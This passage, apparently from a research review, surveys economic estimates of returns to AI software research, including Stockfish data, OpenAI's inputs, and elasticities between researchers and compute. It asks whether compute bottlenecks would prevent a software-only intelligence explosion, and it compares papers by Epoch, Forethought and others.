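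The usual shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut works only once growth has settled to the rate at which rising difficulty exactly offsets rising input. With the fitted parameters, that rate would be about 19% a year, and Stockfish was still improving much faster. Growth approaches the settled rate at a speed of λ times the growth rate of input, here about 9% a year, so a decade of data was far too short for the shortcut to work.

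Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research input affected progress at all. For chess it did (p = 0.004), though the model with research input predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than a model without it. For the whole US economy, they estimated r at about 0.25 from the same data Bloom and colleagues had used to estimate 0.32, but they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Researchers and productivity had risen so smoothly together that 67 years of data held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

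Chess has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, every test takes compute, so the input series is closer to a count of experiments than a count of researchers. The resulting estimate measures what developers gain from more testing, not what automation would add on a fixed stock of chips. Second, developers may have run more tests when improvements were coming easily, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress is an effect of progress on testing. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes the input without otherwise affecting progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but found no convincing one, and said the bias could go in either direction.

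### Four fields with one growth rate each

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of improvement over a period of years. They measured input by counting the researchers who had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. One growth rate cannot determine the equation's parameters, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide prior, which gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the single observation for each field.

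| Field and period | Software efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |

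Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good actions, and SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. SAT solvers have the highest r in the table, even though they improved fairly slowly, because the number of authors in the field grew by only about 8% a year. The two-year doubling time is a rough estimate, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from a paper's claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and from the usual two-year doubling of hardware.

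The median estimates for the four fields other than chess are all above 1. In Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the researchers wrote that none of these results is statistically significant. That is true for three of the fields, but the whole 90% interval for SAT solvers is above 1, as the January 2026 post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* also notes. Chess is the only field with a central estimate below 1, and the researchers gave it more weight than the other four because its data were much better.

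A single observation is not enough to check whether the equation fits the field. The estimate also depends on the choice of prior. Erdil and colleagues had to assume a typical initial pace of progress, and when actual progress was much slower, their method tended to attribute the gap to diminishing returns and produce a lower estimate of r.

The intervals also cover only r, and those for λ are far wider. The median λ for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 6, whereas the estimate for chess is 0.39. If automation raised research input a hundredfold, progress would at first speed up sixfold with the chess value and more than 600-fold with the computer vision median. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r is reasonably accurate even though its two components are not, but forecasting the first year requires λ as well as r.

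### Language models

In a later post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Whitfill repeated the paper count for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. For language models, they counted papers classified as both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate of r is above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide and overlap a good deal, and Ho and Whitfill say their range of estimates straddles 1.

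They thought papers were a poor measure of research input, partly because AI research involves many people training models, whom a count of papers does not capture directly. Their second method uses the inputs of one company, OpenAI, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If software progress has been steady, the ratio of growth rates gives r:

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

The denominator is the growth rate of research input, which is the average of the growth rates of compute and labour, weighted by how much each contributes. These rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about three, each year.

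| Quantity | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| g_A, growth of software efficiency | 1.1 (3-fold a year) | Gains in training efficiency for language models |
| g_K, growth of compute | 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) | OpenAI's annual spending on compute |
| g_L, growth of research labour | 0.85 (2.3-fold a year) | OpenAI's staff numbers |
| ε, weight on compute | 0.67 | Compute's share of research spending |

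The weight rests on the assumption that in a competitive market a company's spending on each input reflects what the input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, added pay in shares and included a broader set of research costs. They used the average, 0.67. The calculation is then:

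r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The estimate of r changes little with the compute share, from 0.99 at 59% to 0.93 at 75%, but it depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year raises r to 2.0, and the ends of his 80% interval, twofold and fiftyfold, give 0.6 and 3.4. Uncertainty about software growth is therefore enough to put r almost anywhere in the range that forecasters argue about.

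The same shortcut overstated r for chess almost threefold. It should cause less error here, because growth settles faster when input grows faster. If λ is between 0.4 and 1, most of the gap would close within a few years at OpenAI's rate of input growth, whereas it would have taken decades at Stockfish's.

### What happens when compute stops growing

The estimate of 0.96 comes from a period when OpenAI's compute and staff were both growing quickly. In a software intelligence explosion, only research labour grows. Ho and Whitfill allow for this with the Cobb–Douglas function, the case in which σ is exactly 1:

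F = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

If K is fixed, research input F grows in proportion to L^(1−ε), where L is the number of researchers. With ε at two-thirds, doubling the researchers multiplies research input by the cube root of 2, an increase of only 26%. The loop then accelerates only if (1 − ε) · r, or r/3, exceeds 1. For OpenAI's inputs, this value is about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates fall below 1 after this adjustment.

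The cut has such a large effect because few of the estimates are far above 1. With a labour weight of one-third, the loop accelerates only if r is above 3. The 2024 median for computer vision drops from 1.4 to 0.5, and the top of its 90% interval to 0.8. The median for reinforcement learning drops from 1.6 to 0.5, and the top of its interval to 1.2. Only the 2024 median for SAT solvers stays above 1, at 1.2, and nobody knows whether a compute weight taken from OpenAI's budget is appropriate for them.

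The cut may even be too small for the estimates based on paper counts. If a paper count tracks only researchers, the method attributes to them some software progress that came from compute, which was growing faster. With OpenAI's growth rates, the right factor would be about a quarter.

Cobb–Douglas is a mild assumption about compute, since it puts no ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve. Erdil and Barnett's σ of 0.7 would be much harsher. So even if they are wrong about σ, a large enough weight on compute can prevent an explosion.

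Two of the forecasts of an explosion also use σ = 1, and much of their disagreement with Ho and Whitfill comes from the weight.

| Estimate | r for all research input | Weight on labour | Returns to labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Davidson and Houlden, middle values | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Greenblatt's growth rates for software and compute are close to Ho and Whitfill's. If he had given labour a weight of one-third, his estimate of 0.9 would have been about 0.4. His weight rests partly on guesswork and theirs rests on a budget, so neither measures what labour contributes. A budget share is a good guide to that contribution only if a company can buy as many chips and hire as many researchers as it wants at the going price, which AI companies often can't.

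With OpenAI's figures unchanged, labour's weight would have to be above 84% for the software feedback loop to accelerate. If software improves tenfold a year, a weight of just under 50% would be enough.

The adjustment also assumes that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as software improved, both inputs would rise together and the full r would apply. At r = 0.96, the loop would still fall just short of accelerating. At r = 2.0, the loop would accelerate even if the compute needed per experiment fell only a quarter as fast, in percentage terms, as software improved.

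### Faults in the data and the model

Ho and Whitfill regard their own estimates as shaky and list several faults, which do not all push in the same direction.

Spillovers from other research probably make estimates of r too low. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers on language processing leaves that work out, and a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out what its researchers learn from universities. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. Ho and Whitfill do not know by how much. They could add papers from computer vision, but many of those have nothing to do with language models, and nobody has good figures for academic compute over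 time. They add that the correction might be small, because ideas from outside the big companies may often fail to work at the scale of frontier models.

Treating software progress as one constant rate could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for a constant rate is quite weak, and they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, a rate estimated from data before those models is too low for recent years, and the estimate of r is too low unless research input also accelerated. The method also treats all software from a given year as equally good.

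Applying the equation far outside the data probably makes the forecast too fast. Jones wrote it for a whole economy, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in a software explosion research input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Trammell objects that the equation puts no hard limit on how much research a lab can do at once. In its simplest form, it also leaves out the need for experiments close to the size of frontier training runs. Both omissions make the equation overstate what a sudden, large increase in automated researchers would achieve.

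Models of the explosion also mostly count researchers, while people who worry about an explosion usually imagine AI systems getting smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. If a smarter researcher is worth many ordinary ones, each software improvement adds more research input than the equation assumes, which raises the effective r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring research output by intelligence would lower r. Ho and Whitfill have very little data on either effect.

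### How Eth and Davidson read the same evidence

Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought before Ho and Whitfill's post, gave most weight to the median estimate for computer vision and less to chess, because they thought vision was more like frontier AI. Epoch's researchers had preferred chess for the quality of its data. The unadjusted estimates for the two fields fall on opposite sides of 1.

They then raised the estimate for two reasons. First, training efficiency leaves out gains from methods that let a model think faster and from work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. They thought that counting these gains might as much as double r. Second, training efficiency misses new abilities. ChatGPT was much more useful than the model it came from, but little of that difference shows up as a saving in compute. They thought that counting new abilities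 might double r again, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate for language models gives some support to the upward revision, but the two doublings are judgements that are not based on a data series.

As a cross-check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%, which implies an r of about 4. This is another ratio of growth rates, and they advised treating it with particular caution. They noted that Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips, so high returns in software would not be unusual among related technologies.

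Eth and Davidson cut their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to account for fixed compute, which amounts to giving labour a weight of one-half. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.3, mostly below the threshold. So if compute matters as much in research as OpenAI's budget implies, an explosion would be less likely than not even if Eth and Davidson's upward revisions are correct.

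### Evidence from 2026

The January 2026 post on evidence for a fast takeoff still relied on the 2024 paper for estimates of r, and said that the paper does not fully correct for the chance that progress both results from research input and attracts more of it. The post calls r the key variable in whether software alone could produce rapid, self-sustaining acceleration. It adds that existing transparency laws mostly do not require disclosure of the evidence that would help settle the question.

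In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, took a more direct approach by estimating the returns to human effort in the contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible. It found that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

Converting this marginal cost into r also requires the total value of the labour spent on the problem so far. If a 1% improvement costs $2,500, r is roughly that total divided by $250,000, so r would be 1 if contestants had put in $250,000 worth of work and 2 if they had put in $500,000. The method measures labour and improvement on the same well-defined problem, which avoids most of the trouble with counting papers. But contestants borrow ideas from the rest of the field, so spillovers remain, and results from a model that trains in minutes are weak evidence about research that needs large experiments.

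### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and from statistics on existing data. They want experiments instead, including controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better training data.

To measure the role of compute, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group innovates. If λ is 0.6 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, halving a team's compute would slow it by about 24%, while halving its staff would slow it by about 13%. With Greenblatt's compute weight of 0.4, the slowdowns would be about 15% and 22%. An experiment that varied both compute and staff could distinguish between the two weights if it had enough teams to average out luck. Varying compute alone would not be enough, because a small effect could mean that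 either the compute weight or λ is low.

Such an experiment would not measure β, which describes how ideas get harder to find as software improves, because it would compare teams at only one time. Modest changes in budget would also reveal little about σ. Besiroglu said the same about the imbalances inside AI labs.

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling experiments to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If small results usually carry over, a lab with a fixed supply of chips could test many more ideas. Where experiments are impractical, they suggest checking whether software advances come mostly from the labs with the most compute, or repeatedly from the same few researchers.

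They do not expect experiments to settle the matter, because researchers would still have to interpret the results with models that may be wrong. Most researchers also lack the compute for some of the tests. Finding out whether an innovation works at the scale of a frontier model takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

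## Estimates of how well researchers can replace compute

Erdil and Barnett took their elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ = 0.7, from data on American factories, while most forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion assume that σ is 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (August 2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. When they treated all research compute alike, they got 2.58, which would mean that enough extra researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. When they counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models, they got about zero, and at zero extra researchers could not make up for a shortage at all.

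### Working backwards from prices

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants research done as cheaply as possible uses about three times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ as the slope of a line:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

- K is research compute, and H is the number of employees.
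- w is the cost of an employee, and p is the price of a unit of compute.
- The constant reflects how much compute matters in research, and each company has its own.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, although the periods they list cover only 25 company-years.

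Many of Whitfill and Wu's figures are rough. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements from DeepMind and OpenAI gave reliable pay figures for some years, and job adverts and salary websites supplied the rest. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. The estimates of research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's known models and assumed that research always used a third as much, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

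### Two ways to count compute

The simpler version of the model assumes that a unit of research compute is equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. But a test on a small model may reveal little about a very large one, so a company may need bigger experiments as its models grow. The other version therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. If the company can learn from experiments a thousandth of that size, it can run a thousand times as many, but this does not affect the estimate of σ as long as the fraction stays constant.

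The table gives Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | All compute alike | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only, which has the best pay data | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
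| Using only the part of pay that follows local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Compute price adjusted | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These standard errors do not account for Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data. When they accounted for it, the standard errors on the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42.

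The two versions give different estimates of σ because compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, training runs use 100 times as much compute, and a company responds by using 30 times as much compute per employee. Measured in compute, this implies a σ of about 1.5. But a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company runs only 0.3 times as many per employee, which implies a σ of about 0.5.

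In an earlier version of the study, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the specification with near-frontier experiments if they had to pick one. They argued that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. They called this argument far from conclusive, because the extra variable can make the estimate worse if both specifications are wrong.

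The estimate near zero is also doubtful because research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the close fit (an R² of 0.98). Once it cancels out, σ depends on how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

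A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with steady software progress. If experiments were the scarce input and their number stayed constant, research input would not have grown, no matter how many people the companies hired. Software could then have kept improving at a steady percentage rate only if ideas were not getting harder to find.

On a fixed stock of chips, the condition for a software explosion depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that r must exceed 1 if σ is above 1, and that r times the weight on labour must exceed 1 if σ is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could cause one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. All three conditions assume that better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need.

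### Problems with the wage and compute data

The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest combination of researchers and compute. One reader doubted this, guessing that Anthropic would work 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. If σ is 1, that guess implies that Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader estimated that it spent only about 0.28 times as much, a ninefold gap. Whitfill and Wu answered that OpenAI's reported 2024 budget implies a ratio of 0.7, which would still leave a gap of about 3.5-fold.

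The same reader suggested several reasons why recorded prices might not reflect what companies pay. AI companies pay employees largely in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. Where Whitfill and Wu had only salary data, they assumed salary was always 40% of total pay. If equity's share of pay has grown, they have understated the rise in the cost of an employee. The same increase in compute per employee would then be a response to a larger change in relative prices, and the true σ would be below 2.58.

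Companies also buy compute for reasons other than research. Since ChatGPT, they have been able to earn money by training and running larger models, and some may be stockpiling chips for when AI can do research. The study treats research compute as a fixed share of training compute, so a bigger training run for a commercial product counts as more research compute. That would also make the estimate of 2.58 too high. Some compute also came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, so a cloud rental price may not be what the company paid.

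The main cost of a new employee may be the time that managers and colleagues spend on training. This cost would have been highest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were growing quickly. Whitfill and Wu agreed that such costs, or bulk discounts on chips, could bias their estimate, and that σ may not be constant. If σ fell as research became more automated, software progress could accelerate and then slow once σ dropped below 1.

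Another reader pointed out that Epoch's list of notable models misses most of the compute companies use. The study's method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that a constant error does not affect the slope, which is true as long as the missing share did not change as compute got cheaper.

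Even with perfect data, 27 observations from four companies would be too few to settle the question. Compute, pay and headcount all rose over the decade, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of prices from other changes. The standard errors are clustered by company, and with only four clusters, such errors are usually too small. The study also treats all employees as interchangeable, so it provides no evidence about researchers who are much smarter or faster than today's.

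### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

In a reply to Erdil and Barnett that Forethought published before this study, Tom Davidson accepts the CES function for the sake of argument but disputes the value from manufacturing. He thinks ρ, which is 1 − 1/σ, most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. That puts σ between 0.83 and 1, so researchers and compute would still be complements. At ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, unlimited researchers on today's chips could make software progress at most 2^5, or 32, times as fast.

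A lab would also take much longer to get near the higher ceiling. The table compares three values of σ, with equal weights on researchers and compute.

| Value of σ | Ceiling on research input | Research labour needed to reach half the ceiling | Research input with 1,000 times today's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, US manufacturing | 5 | 12 times today's | 4.5 |
| 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range | 32 | 14,000 times | 10 |
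| 0.89, Whitfill and Wu with the adjusted compute price | about 325 | 700 million times | 16 |

Davidson concludes that limited compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of software progress. He writes that ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give similar results until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, once labour has grown 1,000-fold, research input is already about three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

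A 32-fold ceiling on research input would allow a large speed-up. If software efficiency tripled every year before automation, λ is 1, and research input jumps to the ceiling on the first day, software improves 36-fold in the first year when r is 1. When r is 2.4, twice Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 for labour alone, it improves about 740-fold. Both gains are well above the tenfold limit that Erdil and Barnett expected, but reaching Davidson's threshold for an explosion, five orders of magnitude in a year, would require an r of about 6 under this ceiling.

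Davidson gives several reasons for thinking that researchers replace compute more easily than workers replace factory equipment.

Economists' estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure how output responds over short periods, and bottlenecks tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods. Davidson cites a hypothesis from Charles Jones that firms given more workers at first lack the equipment to use them well, but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. This argument assumes there are good ways to do AI research with much less compute, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

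The estimates also describe what happens when firms hire more workers of the same kind, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. The median guess was sixfold, though none of the eight has seen such a situation. If the guess is right, better researchers on the same chips would speed up progress by more than the ceiling of 5 for σ = 0.7.

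Davidson finds a low ceiling on the speed-up from adding researchers implausible in itself, and thinks even a 30-fold ceiling is somewhat too low. A lab with unlimited researchers could improve every part of its software, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and run smaller ones, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less optimistic. They expected experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, and suggested that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If they imagined practically unlimited labour, and labour and compute have equal weights, that corresponds to σ between 0.5 and about 0.81, all below Davidson's range.

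He also objects that the CES function assumes the scarcest input limits all research progress. AI companies can improve their systems in several ways, including better scaffolding, better data and extrapolation from small tests, and they need only one of these to work without much compute. But a method that needs little compute helps only until its gains run out, so this argument is stronger for the start of an explosion than for its later stages.

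Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the compute needed for research experiments. A lab that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many automated researchers and, for models of a given ability, twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow on a fixed stock of chips. In the discussion of Whitfill and Wu's study, a reader showed that σ then drops out of the condition for an explosion, which again depends only on r. Whitfill and Wu agreed, provided that the same improvements reduce the compute needed for both automated researchers and experiments. If the compute needed for one falls more slowly and σ is below 1, that one limits the feedback loop.

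If better algorithms make compute go further, its effective price has fallen faster than the rental price. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, their estimate from raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, because companies' increase in compute per employee was then a response to a much larger fall in price. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that researchers and compute are complements. The 0.89 estimate is only about one standard error below 1, though.

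None of this helps if research needs experiments close to frontier size. Companies use better algorithms to train more capable models, so the experiments grow along with the frontier, which cancels out the efficiency gain. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and training them with less and less compute. Davidson also argues that if research needed near-frontier experiments, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

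### Bob and the choice of starting point

A reader commenting on the Forethought post argued that Davidson and Epoch had both used the CES function wrongly. The reader imagined a world with today's chips in which only one person, Bob, works on AI. Bob is as capable as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. With Bob's pace as the starting point and a ρ of about −0.4, the function implies that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold. The reader argued that this must be wrong because real AI companies already make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

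It is a mistake to give researchers and compute equal weights when researchers are extremely scarce. Suppose the weights are equal today and σ is 0.7. A lab with the same chips and a thousandth of the research labour would then have about half a percent of today's research input. For that lab, labour would have a weight of about 95%, and unlimited researchers would speed up its research more than a thousandfold. The fivefold ceiling on the speedup from unlimited researchers therefore depends on compute and labour being about equally scarce at AI companies today, which the reader called an astonishing coincidence given how much faster compute has grown.

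Compute for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom. By the reader's estimate, the number of people doing frontier research had varied by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after allowing for quality and duplicated effort. If compute and researchers were strong complements, companies should also have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they did not. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 reflects the same pattern.

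Davidson found the historical argument against the simple CES model compelling and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2, but he defended the equal weights. He argued that neither input can be abundant today, because AI companies pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute. In Bob's world, companies would pay almost nothing for more chips because Bob could not use the ones he had, so nobody there would think the inputs were balanced.

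Davidson also thought the history was much weaker evidence against a model based on near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments has stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while effective research labour has perhaps risen tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, experiments would have become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers would still be useful, which he considered roughly realistic. Companies would also have to spend more on compute every year just to run the same number of experiments, which would explain the growth in their compute budgets.

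The reader's strongest challenge to this version was to imagine a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's typical technical employee. The reader guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. Given that guess, it would be surprising for a company to gain only a little from having researchers who were all ten times faster and as good as today's best. The gains from better researchers would have to run out at almost exactly the level of the people AI companies now employ.

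Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments. Defending that version would require claiming that more compute would be useless to the slow company. He doubted this, because a company could use extra chips to search automatically through many designs. The reader thought a low ceiling might still be justified by a lopsided model, in which more compute always speeds up research but researchers can raise the value of a given amount of compute only so far.

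Erdil and Barnett's argument is strongest if useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. In that case, neither the history of compute nor the growth of compute budgets rules out strong complementarity, and better algorithms do not raise the ceiling. The factory estimate of 0.7 adds little evidence. Davidson is right that complementarity allows a large temporary speed-up if σ is a little above 0.8, but he bases that value mostly on judgements about what very good researchers could do with limited compute.

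### Evidence from 2026

Whitfill and Wu had not resolved the conflict between their estimates by September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as "inconclusive". They also say it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, which is the assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

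*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, gives σ a much smaller role. It uses a σ of 0.61 from GATE and tries values from 0 to 0.83. In the simulations, uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run. σ matters little because it mainly affects whether AI takes over research tasks quickly enough, and on the central estimates AI does so 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. If σ were zero, AI would still take over tasks about 1.3 times as fast as required. But σ in this model describes how easily one research task replaces another, and the model leaves out experiment compute, so the 2% is not evidence that compute bottlenecks are unimportant.

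Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested more directly how much compute a better researcher can save. In *TasteVal*, they gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. A run could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a type of Nvidia chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt was the benchmark for the models.

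The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the leading models' reduction in compute has doubled about every three months. This supports Davidson's claim that choosing experiments better can replace some compute. If the 2.3-fold reduction applied to a whole AI company, a ceiling of 5 would rise to about 12.

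Applying it that way is a big step, however. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, and a single chip is far from the scale of frontier training. Their measure also leaves out the compute the AI researcher uses to think. With a fixed stock of chips, that would leave less compute for experiments. The saving is in one chip's running time, so it may not carry over to a large cluster running many experiments at once. Ignoring compute use, the models' final scores relative to the experts' have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023.

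Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ itself with randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill proposed, with labs varying both labour and experiment compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Such a survey could rule out a σ close to zero but could not distinguish 0.7 from 1, because managers cannot guess precisely enough. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling the researchers speeds up progress 1.38-fold if σ is 0.7 and 1.41-fold if it is 1.

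Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiments, which would make it affordable to vary the amount of labour much more between teams. If a lab gave some teams a hundred times as much research labour with the same compute, their research input would rise 3.7-fold if σ is 0.7 and tenfold if σ is 1, a difference that would be easy to see. But the AI systems would have to be able to do all the work of the researchers they replace, because otherwise the experiment would measure which tasks AI still cannot do.

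## Evidence that better algorithms need large experiments

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ because one assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Researchers have examined that assumption by studying how much past advances in algorithms helped models of different sizes. If the benefit of a new method appears only in large training runs, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can test few methods at a time, however many automated researchers it runs. If small runs are enough, the lab can run far more tests on the same chips.

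### Which advances need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts seven well-known advances in language modelling into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Compute-dependent advances bring large benefits at high compute but little benefit, or harm, at low compute, while compute-independent advances help about equally at both levels. The paper measures benefit by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Henry Josephson, a member of the team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, presented the results in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter.

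| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text at once instead of one after another | 20–50 | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a small part of a large network for each piece of text | 7–11 | Compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to some of the earlier words instead of all of them | 4.8–7 | Compute-dependent |
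| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when a finished model writes text | About 1 | Compute-dependent |
| Rotary position embeddings | Tell the model how far apart two words are | 1.7 | Compute-independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.67 | Compute-independent |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the same calculation to suit a chip's memory | About 1, but 2–4 times faster | Compute-independent |

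Most of the figures come from the papers that introduced the methods. For example, the best earlier English-to-French translation system took about 23 times as much compute to train as the smaller of the two original Transformers. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 31 million. Sanderson and colleagues warn that other differences between the two models also affect this comparison.

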